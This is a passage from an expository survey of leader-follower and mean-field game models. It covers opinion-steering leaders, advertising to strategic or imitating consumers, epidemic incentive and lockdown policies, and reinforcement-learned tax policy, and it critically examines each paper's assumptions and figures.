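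The leader in the simulation by Zimper and colleagues also plans ahead. Their model has 99 followers and one leader, with opinions on a circle of length 1. Everyone ignores views more than about 0.15 away from their own. The followers began in two loose clusters, around 0.25 and 0.65, and without a leader the clusters became more distinct. The leader started at 0.8 and could change strategy at five points in time, as a politician might after each opinion poll. It gathered most of the followers into a single cluster. With more randomness, the final cluster was smaller and more spread out.

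This leader's objective was to minimize its distance from the followers plus the control effort, with no target opinion, so gathering them anywhere on the circle counted as success. Moving them to an opinion chosen in advance could be considerably harder.

### Leaders who emerge and fade

People gain and lose influence, and a government may not know in advance whom to approach. *Mean-Field Selective Optimal Control via Transient Leadership* (Albi, Almi and colleagues, 2021) gives each person an opinion x and a probability λ of being a follower. Both change over time, and the control acts only on people whose λ is low, so the controller works through whoever is influential at the moment.

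In the simulations, followers tended to become leaders where few leaders held similar opinions, and leaders tended to become followers where few followers did. Most followers started with opinions around 0.3 and most leaders around 0.7, while the controller's target was −0.5. Followers were influenced by other followers whose opinions were within 0.25 of their own and by leaders within 0.5. The controller gave 35% of the weight to the target and 65% to staying near the followers. Without control, the groups stayed apart and reached no consensus. With control, the leaders' opinions moved past those of the followers and drew them towards the target.

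In a second test, two groups of leaders competed for followers who started around 0. Without control, most followers ended up near 0.65, the starting position of the "populistic" leaders, who interacted with a wider range of people. When the controller directed the "radical" leaders towards −0.75, a much larger share of followers moved there, although the populistic leaders kept some.

Each of these leaders has the same weight, 1/N, as everyone else. Their combined influence does not vanish as the population grows, because their share of the population does not shrink and followers respond to them from further away. In a large city, the controller therefore has to direct many people and know at every moment who has influence.

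### How much influence do the models assume?

One way to compare the simulations is by how strongly one leader pulls on a follower, compared with how strongly another follower does. These ratios follow from settings the modellers chose.

| Simulation | Controlled individuals | Pull of one leader relative to one follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | The crowd does not reach the target |
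| Leader with 10% of the weight | 1 in 10,000 | About 1,100 | The crowd reaches the target |
| Opinion leaders in conversations | 5% | About 200 | The crowd moves towards the target |
| Leader subject to random shocks | 1 in 100 | About 50, within listening distance | Most followers form one cluster |

In the conversation model, the leaders together influence each follower ten times as strongly as all the followers combined, so their success is unsurprising. The mathematics shows how to use such influence efficiently and that the best strategy approaches a limit as the crowd grows, but it does not show that anyone has this much influence. The celebrities and officials a government might recruit reach more people than an ordinary resident does, but that doesn't mean they can change those people's opinions. Followers who chose strategically might also discount a leader they knew was controlled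 by someone else.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed weight. If the leader's weight were really 1% rather than the assumed 10%, only about a third of the gap would close in 400 units of time, instead of 98%. A government would need to measure this weight before relying on the model, for example through experiments with informed minorities.

Another approach is to calculate how much influence the controller needs. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (Di Bernardo, 2026) reviews such work on movement in space. It separates direct control, in which every individual receives instructions, from indirect control, in which a few leaders or herders steer the rest. In both, the controller describes the population as a density, designs a control that moves this density towards the desired one, and converts this control into instructions for individuals. It then estimates the new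 density from their positions and repeats these steps. Under indirect control, only the leaders receive instructions, but the controller has to track both groups.

Di Bernardo and collaborators derived the minimum total mass of leaders needed to produce a given arrangement of followers when leaders repel followers. This minimum depends on the arrangement, how randomly the followers move, and the strength and range of the repulsion. In a related problem, herders drive scattered individuals to a goal, as dogs do with sheep. The number of herders required grows with the size of the herd, but more slowly. This result lies between the two cases considered earlier, in which the controller directs a fixed number of people or a fixed share of the population.

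These results do not carry over directly to opinions, because a herder can move to the far side of a flock and drive it by repulsion, whereas an opinion leader usually has to attract people. The guarantees also apply to densities rather than finite numbers of individuals, and Di Bernardo notes that the errors from converting between the two remain largely unquantified. The procedure has worked with up to 100 robots, most of them simulated, but those experiments controlled the robots directly.

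## How can a leader shift opinions when people respond strategically?

In these models, people choose their opinions by weighing what they already think against what others think and what a leader tells them, rather than drifting towards the opinions around them. The one-shot opinion campaign is a simple example. Published models add stubborn groups, a choice between two options, rival leaders and followers who only imitate others. Their results are theorems, calculations and simulations, and none of the papers discussed here uses data on real opinions or purchases.

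### Stubborn groups

A leader first needs to know what the population would do by itself. Bauso, Pesenti and Tolotti, in *Opinion Dynamics and Stubbornness via Multi-Population Mean-Field Games*, study a population without a leader. They divide it into groups, each with its own starting opinions and its own level of stubbornness α_i, between 0 and 1. A member of group i who holds the opinion x and changes it at speed u receives, at each moment,

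(1 − α_i) Σ_j ν_ij ln m_j(x) − α_i(x − c_i)² − βu².

Here m_j(x) measures how common the opinion x is in group j, ν_ij is the weight that group i gives to group j, and c_i is group i's starting average. Under this formula, people do better when they hold popular opinions, and worse the further they are from their group's starting average and the more effort they put into changing their minds.

If the opinions in group j follow a normal distribution with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j, then ln m_j(x) equals a constant minus (x − μ_j)²/(2σ_j²). The desire for popularity therefore pulls people towards the group's mean. The pull is stronger when the group's opinions are less spread out, and halving the standard deviation makes it four times as strong.

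The full game is impractical to solve, so Bauso and colleagues assume that people are myopic and plan as if every group's opinions will stay as they are. Each person then moves towards a weighted average of the groups' present means and their own group's starting average. The outcome depends on how many groups are stubborn, provided that each group influences every other at least indirectly and that the spread of opinion within each group has settled:

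- If no group is stubborn, all the groups converge on one opinion.
- If exactly one group is stubborn, even slightly, all the groups end up at its starting average.
- If two stubborn groups start from different averages, they never fully agree.

The last theorem rules out exact agreement, but groups can still come close to it. Suppose two groups start at 0 and 1, and let r be the pull of a group's own past relative to the pull of the other group. If r is 1 for both, their averages settle at 1/3 and 2/3. If r is 0.01 for the group that started at 0 and 1 for the other, they settle at about 0.98 and 0.99, and few governments would worry about a gap of 0.01. A leader therefore needs to know how stubborn the groups are, as well as how many are stubborn.

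Myopic residents would ignore the promises of future messages that the health authority's campaign relied on. But if they also assumed the current message was permanent, it would shift their opinions, and the authority would no longer need to commit in advance.

### An advertiser who moves first

*A dynamic collective choice model with an advertiser* (Salhab, Malhamé and Le Ny, 2016) adds a leader and requires followers to choose between two options by a deadline T. Its example is an anti-smoking campaign. A teenager's inclination x runs from −1 for a nonsmoker to 1 for a smoker, and peers look down on anyone still undecided at the deadline. The government spends v on the campaign, which gradually builds up an influence y.

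Each teenager chooses an effort u to change their inclination, and minimises

∫ [½q(x − αm − Ky)² + ½ru²] dt + ½M × (squared distance from x(T) to the nearer option).

The average inclination is m, α sets the strength of peer influence, and K turns the campaign's influence into a pull towards the advertised option. The government minimises

∫ ½r₀v² dt + ½M₀(m(T) − p₂)²,

where p₂ is the option it advertises. It thus weighs its spending against the distance between the final average and its goal.

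To find the followers' equilibrium, one first takes the campaign and the path of the average as given. Each follower then finds the best way to reach each option and picks the better of the two. In one dimension, everyone who starts below some threshold chooses one option and everyone who starts above it chooses the other. The threshold determines how many people choose each option, which determines the average, which in turn shifts the threshold.

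As with the payment apps, several equilibria may exist if people start out alike and care a lot about their peers. Salhab and colleagues prove that if starting inclinations are spread widely enough, only one equilibrium exists and the advertiser has a best campaign. If the inclinations are evenly spread and some further technical conditions hold, they can also calculate that campaign. They guess the share of people choosing each option, solve the resulting linear equations for the advertiser and the followers, and adjust the guess until it matches the share those equations produce.

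In their simulation, 6,000 people started evenly spread between −25 and 5 and chose between options at −20 and 20. Advertising raised the share who chose 20 from 16% to 87%. These shares imply that the threshold moved from about 0 to about −21, so even people who started at −20, the location of the other option, chose 20. The size of this effect depends on the chosen parameters. The advertiser's cost function gave missing the goal 200 times the weight of spending, and nothing limited how much influence a campaign could build up. The simulation shows that a campaign can shift most of a population in this model, but it doesn't measure how strongly advertising affects smoking.

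### Followers who choose how open to be

Advertising in that model reaches everyone equally, whereas in a social network people listen to particular others. A standard description of this is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen:

next opinion = θ × (weighted average of neighbours' opinions) + (1 − θ) × (own starting opinion).

The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the person's openness. A person with θ below 1 never entirely abandons their starting opinion, unlike someone who only copies their neighbours.

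Suppose two friends both start at 1, and each gives equal weight to the other and to a leader who stays at 0. If their openness is 0.5, their opinions move from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.69, and settle at 0.67. If their openness is 0.9, they settle at 0.18. The leader's success depends heavily on openness, which the rule treats as a fixed trait.

Rastgoftar (2025), in *Steering Opinion through Dynamic Stackelberg Optimization*, lets followers choose it. The leaders are stubborn individuals who listen to nobody, and their lever is how far they depart from their own starting opinions. They want the followers' opinions to be near a target of 0 but dislike departing from their own. At each step, the followers choose their openness to minimise

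½[(sum of followers' next opinions)² + ε × (sum of squared openness)].

The followers therefore share the leaders' target for their average opinion and object only to being open. A single optimisation also sets everyone's openness at once, so the followers act as a team. This is closer to coordinating people who already share a goal than to persuading people who don't.

Despite its large-population theme, the model tracks each person in a finite network instead of taking a mean-field limit. The simulation has 96 followers and two leaders. The optimisation has one variable for each follower, so it grows with the population, the difficulty that mean-field methods avoid.

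The leaders' advantage is also doubtful. Rastgoftar describes the model as a Stackelberg game, but the algorithm alternates between computing the leaders' best plan with the followers' openness held fixed and computing the followers' best openness with the leaders' plan held fixed. If this process settles, each side is making a best response to the other, as in simultaneous play. A Stackelberg leader would also account for how its plan affects the followers' openness.

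In the simulation, the leaders started at −1 and 1 with the followers between them, so the target was already in the middle of the population. The leaders' cost fell to zero over 19 steps, but this is weak evidence of successful steering. The cost at each step includes only the remaining steps, so it tends to shrink towards the end anyway.

### Two leaders who compete or cooperate

Most populations hear from more than one leader. In *Mean Field Analysis of Two-Party Governance*, Chu, Ng and colleagues (2023) ask whether followers are better off when two leaders compete or cooperate. Competing leaders play a Nash equilibrium, while cooperating leaders minimise the sum of their costs. In both cases, the leaders anticipate the followers' mean-field equilibrium, which depends on both leaders' policies.

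Cooperation can't raise the leaders' combined cost, although one leader may end up worse off unless the other compensates it. The effect on followers is less obvious. A small example with invented numbers shows the main mechanism. Suppose each of two parties chooses an effort e, which brings it a benefit of e at a cost of ½e². The effort also brings the other party a benefit of se, where s may be negative. Each party chooses an effort of 1 if they compete, because it ignores this side effect, and 1 + s if they cooperate and count it.

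Cooperation raises each party's effort from 1 to 1.5 if s is 0.5, and lowers it to 0.5 if s is −0.5. Either way, the parties' combined net benefit rises by 0.25. Followers who benefit from the parties' efforts gain from cooperation only if s is positive, while followers harmed by them gain only if s is negative.

Chu and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds in a linear-quadratic game with two symmetric leaders. The table shows which arrangement gives followers the lower cost.

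| | The leaders share an interest | The leaders' interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' interests match the leaders' | Cooperation | Competition |
| Followers' interests oppose the leaders' | Competition | Cooperation |

Whether the interests match depends partly on where the followers start. In a numerical example, the leaders' states y₁ and y₂ start at 2 and 4, and a follower with state x bears a cost that grows with the square of

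x − 0.1m + 0.5y₁ + y₂,

where m is the followers' average. The leaders share an interest here, because each benefits when the other's state moves towards zero. Cooperating leaders therefore bring their combined level down faster. This helps followers who start at 5, since the leaders' states add to their own. It hurts followers who start at −5, because the leaders' positive states were offsetting their negative one.

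Followers in this example do better under cooperation than under competition only if they start above about −3.78. When Chu and colleagues reverse the signs of the leaders' effects on each other, so that the leaders' interests conflict, followers instead do better under cooperation only if they start below about −3.41.

In the symmetric model behind the table, neither the leaders' costs nor the way their states change depends on the followers. The leaders therefore have no reason to steer the followers, who live with the consequences of what the leaders do to each other. The paper gives two-party voting as an application, but a party that needs votes does have a reason to steer voters.

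Chu and colleagues partly address this by proving that the ranking survives small changes to the model, including making the leaders depend slightly on the followers. In one example, the largest change that preserved the ranking grew almost in proportion to the difference between the followers' costs under competition and cooperation, so the result is most robust where the choice matters most to followers. The proof still doesn't cover leaders who mainly want to win followers over.

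### Firms that compete for followers

*Mean Field Game Model for an Advertising Competition in a Duopoly* (Carmona and Dayanıklı, 2022) describes two firms that act as leaders and whose sole aim is to win followers. They sell products of equal quality at prices they do not control. Each firm chooses an advertising level, a₁ or a₂, defined as the square root of its advertising spending. Advertising makes a product seem better than it is.

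Each consumer chooses the share x of their purchases that goes to product 1. They dislike departing from their initial share x₀ and from the average share m, and they enjoy some variety. With equal weights on loyalty and conformity, the best response is

x = (x₀ + m + a₁ − a₂ + 1)/4.

Averaging over all consumers gives firm 1's market share,

m = (m₀ + a₁ − a₂ + 1)/3,

where m₀ is its initial share. Only the difference in advertising matters to consumers, so any advertising that the rival matches is wasted.

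Firm 1 minimises

−[a₁(1 − m) − a₂m] − (a₁ + 1)/(a₂ + 1) + ½ca₁².

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which the firm wins customers from its rival, minus the rate at which it loses them. The fraction rewards the firm for advertising more than its rival does, and the last term is the cost of advertising. Firm 2 has the corresponding objective.

Carmona and Dayanıklı compare two versions of this game. In the first, firms and consumers choose simultaneously, so each firm takes the market share as given. In the second, the firms still choose simultaneously with each other, but both anticipate how consumers will respond. The table shows what their formulas give when advertising is cheap (c = 0.01) and firm 1 starts with 30% of the market.

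| | Firms take the market share as given | Firms anticipate consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's advertising level | 52.0 | 1.5 |
| Firm 2's advertising level | 51.8 | 1.2 |
| Firm 1's final market share | 49.9% | 52% |
| Firm 1's cost | 12.3 | −1.2 |

When the firms anticipate consumers' reactions, firm 1's spending, the square of its advertising level, falls by more than 99.9%. The smaller firm can also overtake its rival, which never happens when the firms take the market share as given. Carmona and Dayanıklı conclude that firms should study how consumers react, because otherwise they advertise far too much.

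Advertising accounts for only part of firm 1's rise. Its share would grow from 30% to 43% even if neither firm advertised, because consumers in this model like variety and so buy more of the less popular product. The difference in advertising between the two firms adds the other 9 percentage points.

The advice to advertise less also depends on an unusual objective. These firms value the rate at which they win customers rather than the number they have. A firm that takes the market share as given assumes it can keep winning customers at the same rate however much it advertises. A firm with foresight realises that a larger share leaves it fewer customers to win and more to lose, so it advertises less.

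If the firms valued market share itself, foresight would lead them to advertise more instead of less. A firm that took its share as given would see no point in advertising to increase it, just as the health authority sent no message when it moved at the same time as the residents. So the comparison doesn't show that leaders who anticipate their followers generally spend less on persuasion.

### Influencing people who imitate

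Some people do what most others do without weighing the costs. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, study populations in which a share α is rational and the rest imitate. In their equilibrium, every rational person best-responds to the whole population's behaviour, and every imitator chooses the most popular option. Imitators can't tell who is rational, so they include other imitators' choices when judging what is popular.

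Their main example has three products. Every rational buyer prefers product 1 to product 2 and product 2 to product 3, whatever anyone else buys. If everyone is rational, everyone buys product 1. Now suppose that 40% are rational and 60% imitate. There are three equilibria:

- Everyone buys product 1.
- The rational 40% buy product 1 and the imitators buy product 2.
- The rational 40% buy product 1 and the imitators buy product 3.

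In the last two, the imitators buy a product because it is the most popular, but it is the most popular only because they buy it. Vyas and colleagues state that these extra equilibria exist even when up to two-thirds of buyers are rational. But by their own definition, the imitators' product must be the most popular, so in this example the imitators must outnumber the rational buyers.

A manufacturer that earns more from product 2 can exploit this. Vyas and colleagues describe a Stackelberg game in which the leader first creates an influence, for example through celebrities or heavy advertising. The imitators then choose the option this influence favours most, and the rational buyers respond. No campaign would work on the rational buyers, but a manufacturer that wants to sell as much of product 2 as possible should direct the imitators to it, which raises its share from 0 to 60%.

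Once the imitators have settled on product 2, the manufacturer can stop advertising because the product will stay popular on its own. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need to commit to future messages, unlike the health authority.

The hard part is starting the shift. Vyas and colleagues assume that the leader can create any influence it likes at no cost. But if everyone already buys product 1, imitators will keep buying it until product 2 becomes more popular, so the manufacturer must move more than half of all buyers directly. Since it can't move the rational ones, it has to win over more than five-sixths of the imitators before the rest will follow. Launching a new product when no product is popular yet should be much easier.

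The manufacturer's success hurts the imitators. If the products are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a buyer, the average value falls from 3 to 2.4, and the imitators bear the entire loss. Vyas and colleagues prove that imitators never do better than rational players in the same equilibrium, but they can do better than they would if everyone were rational.

This happens in a game where people share a radio channel. A user who transmits at power i receives i(1 − c), where c is the average power. Rational users all transmit at the full power of 1, so c is 1 and nobody receives anything. Suppose 90% of users imitate and a regulator leads them to use half power, while the rational users stay at full power. The average power is then 0.55, so each imitator receives 0.225 and each rational user 0.45. Users receive about 0.248 on average, close to the best possible 0.25.

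A leader who cannot steer the imitators may prefer not to give them more options. Vyas and colleagues show this with the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse. Drivers choose between two routes, each with a toll of 1 and a stretch where the delay grows with traffic. A new link lets them avoid both tolls by using both congested stretches. If the congestion cost of each stretch is 0.7 times the share of drivers using it, the link raises the average cost for rational drivers from 1.35 to 1.40.

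If 90% of drivers imitate, the average cost without the link is 1.57, because the imitators crowd onto one route. Opening the link lowers the average to 1.40 if the imitators all take the new route, but raises it to 1.61 if they stay on an old one. So whether the link is worth building depends on whether the planner can influence which route the imitators take.

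## How has the approach been used to plan epidemic policy?

Epidemic models add a disease to the contacts example, so that people's contacts now affect the risk of infection later. Each person is susceptible, infected or recovered and chooses a level of social contact. In *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics*, Aurell, Carmona and colleagues (2020) developed such a model, in which the government first announces guidelines and can also pay people to follow them.

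### A disease that spreads through people's choices

Let a be a person's contact level, where 1 is normal life and 0 is complete isolation. A susceptible person catches the disease at the rate

β × a × a_I × I,

where β measures how easily the disease spreads, a_I is the average contact level of infected people, and I is the infected share of the population. With β = 0.25 per day and 10% of people infected, the risk at normal contact levels is 2.5% a day. If susceptible and infected people both halve their contacts, the risk falls to a quarter of that. Infected people recover at a rate of 0.1 per day, so the illness lasts ten days on average.

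The government announces guidelines g_S, g_I and g_R for the three groups. The daily costs are

- ½c(a − g_S)² for a susceptible person,
- ½(a − g_I)² + c_I for an infected person, where c_I is the burden of being ill,
- ½(a − g_R)² for a recovered person.

Infected and recovered people follow their guidelines exactly, because their contacts no longer affect their own health. A susceptible person chooses

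a = g_S − (β/c) g_I I (V_I − V_S),

where V_I and V_S are the future costs that an infected and a susceptible person expect. Susceptible people are therefore more cautious than the guideline, especially when many others are infected. The effect is small with the values that Aurell and colleagues use, c = 10 and c_I = 1. Ten days of illness cost 10, so even with a fifth of the population infected, susceptible people cut their contacts by at most 0.05.

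The cost function also makes compliance easy. In the contacts example, residents weighed a penalty against their wish for 12 contacts. Here the guideline replaces that wish, so someone told to keep to 0.7 is happiest at 0.7 or below, and a lockdown does not in itself make the public worse off. Without payments, nobody in the model exceeds a guideline, although refusal to comply was part of the reason for the research.

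Aurell and colleagues first compared four fixed scenarios over 50 days, starting with 10% of people infected: free spread, voluntary caution without restrictions, a lockdown in the last ten days and a lockdown in the first ten. Each scenario had fewer infections than the one before. The early lockdown avoided a peak around day 15 but led to another around day 28. They conclude that early action works better, but the late lockdown was a weak comparison because, with these settings, a freely spreading disease would have infected more than 80% of people by the time that lockdown began on day 40.

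### The gap between selfish and cooperative behaviour

People take too few precautions voluntarily because they ignore the risk they create for others. Economists measure the resulting loss with the price of anarchy, which compares the selfish outcome with the cooperative one. In the contacts example, it was 40/36, or about 1.11.

Cho (2020), in *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing*, calculates this gap for an epidemic. In the model, healthy people prefer to have 5 contacts and infected people prefer 3. In the selfish equilibrium, susceptible people have fewer than 5, which lowers the peak of the epidemic, but infected people still have 3 because they gain nothing from having fewer. Cho proves that infected people always have more contacts in this equilibrium than in the cooperative outcome. In the basic simulation, infected people cooperate by having no contacts,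 while everyone else lives normally. If 70% of people are infected at the start, it is better to isolate the susceptible until infections fall, and then isolate the infected instead.

Selfishness lowers total utility by about 11% when the disease is extremely contagious, and by up to 45% when recovery is very slow. These percentages depend on where the utility scale starts, because adding the same amount to everyone's daily utility would shrink them without changing anyone's behaviour. The comparison between diseases is more informative, since it suggests that intervention is worth most when people stay infectious for a long time.

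Cho also penalizes the planner for moving people away from their selfish choices. The planner should then focus on restraining infected people after the peak, when there are fewer of them and susceptible people are beginning to go out again.

A government that cannot dictate everyone's contacts can still limit them through a lockdown. *Mean Field Game Approach to Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo, 2024) models young, adult and retired people who meet at school, at work, at home and in the community. It finds that partial lockdowns, within which people still choose selfishly, close part of the gap between the outcome of unrestricted selfish choice and the outcome if the government could set everyone's contacts. *A social structure description of epidemics propagation* (2022) optimises the lockdown rules in a similar model. It finds that retired people cut their contacts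 further than the lockdown requires, while young people and adults make almost the same effort as each other.

In the simulations of *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic* (2021), making such limits stricter benefits more vulnerable people at the expense of less vulnerable ones, although one limit minimises the average cost. Bremaud and colleagues find that the best strategy can switch suddenly as they vary the size of the population or the date at which something such as a vaccine ends the epidemic. A government that is unsure when a vaccine will arrive may therefore be unsure which kind of policy to follow, as well as how strict to make it.

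### Paying people to be careful

In principle, a government can achieve more with payments than with limits. In the full model of Aurell and colleagues, the government offers a contract with guidelines and a final payment, which can depend on each person's health history. People reject the contract if their expected total cost exceeds a threshold κ.

The government chooses the total cost that each person expects at the start and how much an infection at each moment would add to it. This added cost determines how careful susceptible people are. The government then tracks each person's costs through their health history and sets the final payment so that the total matches what it promised. Any contract built this way puts the population in equilibrium, so the government can solve a single control problem instead of solving the population's game for every possible payment.

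The problem is even simpler if people value a unit of payment as much as a unit of cost. The government must compensate people for any expected cost above κ, so it bears their costs as well as its own. It can then choose the contact level of susceptible people almost as if it controlled them, and set the level for infected people through their guideline. In this idealised case, incentives remove most of the conflict between private and public interest.

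The payments may have to be very large, however. Suppose 10% of people are infected, g_I is 0.7, and the government wants susceptible people to stay 0.1 below their guideline. With c = 10, the contract must make catching the disease cost

10 × 0.1 / (0.25 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 57.

The illness itself accounts for at most 5 of the 57 in the version Aurell and colleagues solve, so the rest would have to come from paying people less if they fall ill. If only 1% were infected, the figure would be about 570, because a small daily risk changes behaviour only if the loss from infection is large. Lowering the guideline changes behaviour much more easily in this model, since people lose nothing by adopting a new one. In the simulation, people's contacts stay close to the guidelines.

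A larger version of the model adds people who have caught the disease but are not yet infectious, and people who die of it. The optimal policy flattens the infection curve compared with uncontrolled spread. Susceptible people again choose fewer contacts than the guideline recommends when they do not feel safe enough.

### When the government has a limited budget

Liu and Dayanıklı replace the final payment with a budget that the government spends on distancing and vaccination. If S, I and R are the shares of people in each state and v is the vaccination rate among susceptible people, daily spending in their simulation is

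0.1(1 − g_S)S + 0.2(1 − g_I)I + 0.1(1 − g_R)R + 0.5vS.

The government starts with a budget of 1 for 70 days. It may overspend, but it then incurs a penalty equal to the square of the overspend. It also incurs a penalty for departing from the health authority's recommendations, which are contact levels of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95 for the three groups and a vaccination rate of 0.02 per day.

The simulations use only this one budget, but the equations show how a tighter one affects distancing. For recovered people, whose contacts do not spread the disease, the best guideline is

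g_R = 0.95 + 2DR,

where D is the amount by which the government expects to overspend. If half the population has recovered and D is 0.05, g_R rises to 1 and recovered people face no restrictions. Overspending also pushes the guidelines for the other two groups upwards, but there the government has to weigh the saving against the infections it would cause. The effect on vaccination could go either way, because vaccines cost money now and save the cost of isolating people later.

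Liu and Dayanıklı compared the optimal policy with almost no regulation and with following the recommendations exactly. The optimal policy led to visibly fewer infections than either. It spent more on vaccination than the recommendations required, especially early on, and generally less on distancing. The budget ran down faster at first than under the recommended policy, but the final deficit was much smaller.

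They conclude that governments should act early, but this result depends heavily on the assumed costs. At the recommended contact level, isolating an infected person costs 0.08 a day, or 1 over an average illness of 12.5 days. Vaccinating someone costs 0.5, and nobody in the model refuses. Infections matter to the simulated government mainly because of the cost of isolating people. Having half the population infected would directly add only 0.00025 a day to the government's cost, half as much as moving one group's guideline 0.1 away from the recommendation.

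The method is least reliable when the budget is tight, because the equations can give a policy outside the permitted range if the initial budget is very small or vaccines are very expensive. Liu and Dayanıklı chose settings that avoid this. Their 70-day simulation is also far longer than the periods for which their proof guarantees a unique solution.

### What the government can observe

A contract that depends on health histories requires the government to know who has been infected and when. If it pays people less when they fall ill, it gives them a reason to hide an infection. *Incentives, lockdown, and testing* (Hubert, Mastrolia and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the government sees only the shares of susceptible and infected people in the population, and not how hard people try to avoid contact. The government announces a tax, due at the end of the period, that depends on how infections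 develop in the population. It can also pay for testing, which makes the course of the epidemic less uncertain and lets the government isolate people who test positive. In the paper's formula, a testing effort that cuts the random fluctuations to a quarter of their size also halves transmission.

| | What the government observes | What it sets | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurell and colleagues | Each person's health history | Guidelines and a final payment | Many self-interested people |
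| Hubert and colleagues | Total shares of susceptible and infected people | A tax and a level of testing | The population, acting as one |
| Liu and Dayanıklı | Only the starting situation | Guidelines and vaccination | Many self-interested people |

In simulations by Hubert and colleagues, infections without any policy peak at up to 17.5% of the population, and 60% to 80% of people catch the disease over 200 days. A tax keeps infections low for most of the period, but people relax towards the end and the epidemic may return. With both a tax and testing, people can live almost normally while infections stay low. The government's result is then −0.287, about 15% worse than the −0.249 it would get if it could observe and enforce everyone's contacts.

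It is not a price of anarchy, because the population acts as a single player with no selfish members. A real tax on a city's total infections would give each resident almost no reason to stay at home. Incentive rules based on the population's average action have the same weakness. Aurell and colleagues avoid this problem by tying the payment to each person's own health, but this requires much more surveillance.

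### Where the numbers come from

The figures for the disease have some basis in data. Aurell and colleagues take the ten-day illness and a basic reproduction number of 2.5, the average number of people one case infects at the start, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's figures for Covid-19. Hubert and colleagues use a reproduction number of 2.0, which lies within published estimates. Liu and Dayanıklı base their settings partly on earlier modelling work, and these settings imply a reproduction number of 6.25 at normal contact levels. Even some of the disease values are unrealistic. In the larger model of Aurell and colleagues, people become infectious on average half a day after catching the virus, whereas with Covid-19 this usually takes several days.

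The figures for people's preferences and the government's priorities are illustrative. Aurell and colleagues chose theirs to balance the terms of the cost function and rule out extreme behaviour. Hubert and colleagues call their own "relatively arbitrary" and say estimating them would take an extensive sociological and economic study. These choices affect the conclusions. For example, Hubert and colleagues find that fear of infection is not enough to contain the epidemic, but their model makes fear grow with the cube of the infected share. With 10% of the population infected, the fear term is 0.0005 a day, a tenth of the term for the discomfort of halving contacts.

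None of these papers reports that a government has used its model. According to Bremaud and colleagues, the models used to advise governments either leave out changes in people's contacts over time or rely on a good deal of guesswork about them, so their predictions hold only for a short time.

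## How has the approach been used for taxes and energy policy?

In models of taxes and energy, people affect one another mainly through prices, rather than by spreading a disease as in the epidemic models. When a household works more, it slightly lowers the wage for everyone else, and when a producer sells more electricity, it slightly lowers the price of electricity. The leader changes the financial payoff of each choice and has to predict where prices will settle once everyone has adjusted.

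### Why past data can mislead a tax authority

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because they reflect how people responded to the old one. Economists usually address this problem, known as the Lucas critique, by modeling the individual choices that produce the patterns and working out how the new policy would change those choices.

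A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose a household that works h hours at a wage w pays tax at the rate τ and maximises

(1 − τ)wh − ½h²,

where the second term is the burden of long hours. Its best response is h = (1 − τ)w. Let the wage be 2 − H, where H is the average number of hours, so that labour earns less when there is more of it. In equilibrium h equals H, which gives H = 2(1 − τ)/(2 − τ).

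At a tax rate of 20%, households work 0.89 hours at a wage of 1.11, and the government collects 0.20 from each. If the government raises the rate to 60%, households work less, which makes labour scarce and raises the wage to 1.43. Households therefore cut their hours less than they would at a fixed wage, and the government collects 0.49 from each. It would collect 0.30 if the wage stayed at 1.11, and 0.59 if households also kept working the same hours.

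A leader-follower model is meant to produce the last of these figures. It addresses the Lucas critique only to the extent that it describes households' preferences accurately, and it assumes that a new tax won't change those preferences.

### An economy of learning households

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the Lucas critique, and models a whole economy as a Stackelberg mean-field game. Each year, the government sets taxes and public spending to promote economic growth. Households then decide how much to work and what share of their income to save, with their long-term utility in mind.

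Markets connect these decisions. The wage adjusts until the labour that households offer, weighted by their productivity, equals the labour that firms want. Banks lend household savings to firms as capital and to the government as debt. A household doesn't need to know what any other particular household does, because other households' choices affect it only through totals such as the supply of labour and capital.

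The government and households learn in a simulator called TaxAI, using an actor-critic method like that of Zeng and colleagues. In each simulated year, the government acts first, and each household then responds to the new taxes and its own situation. The program stores the results and trains the critics and policies on random samples of them. All households share one policy but act differently because their circumstances differ.

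With 1,000 households, a critic would need thousands of inputs to take in each household's situation and decisions, so Mi and colleagues give the critic the distribution of situations and decisions instead. They prove that this loses nothing if households are interchangeable, since swapping two of them changes neither the economy nor the distribution. But the program may summarise the distribution by a few figures, such as its mean and variance, and the proof does not cover that step. The effect of a tax on the richest 1% depends on the top end of the distribution, which a mean and a variance describe poorly.

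### Does this government really lead?

The first version of the paper defined an equilibrium as a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. This is closer to simultaneous choice than to leadership, and the difference can greatly affect tax revenue. If the government in the example wants to maximize revenue and takes hours and wages as given, its best response is always a 100% tax. Households respond by not working, and revenue is zero. A government that moves first and anticipates the response chooses a rate of 67% and collects 0.50 from each household.

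A later version corrects the definition so that the government maximises its own reward given that households respond optimally to whichever policy it chooses, as in the leader-first definition given earlier. The corrected definition does not specify which equilibrium the government should expect if a policy leads to several.

The algorithm fits the new definition less well. Like Zeng and colleagues' algorithm, it improves the leader's policy as if the population's current behaviour were fixed, so it misses any same-year change in working hours. It can pick up later effects, such as a fall in saving that leaves firms with less capital the following year. In the one-period example, however, the same calculation would push the tax to 100%. Households relearn their behaviour as training continues, but two sides that keep adjusting to each other may well end in a mutual best response.

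Mi and colleagues measure the households' exploitability, which is the ε of an approximate equilibrium, and report that the households come close to a best response. They also report the government's reward, but a high reward in one simulation does not rule out another policy that would do better once households had readjusted. A direct test would be to fix several alternative tax policies, retrain the households under each, and compare the results.

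### How the learned taxes compare with others

Mi and colleagues compared their learned policy with an economy without government intervention and with three other approaches to taxation. These included the 2022 US federal tax schedule and the AI Economist, an earlier system that also uses reinforcement learning. The AI Economist first trains households in an economy without taxes, then keeps training them while a program learns to tax them.

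The third follows a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which sets the marginal tax rate at each income as

(1 − G) / (1 − G + αe).

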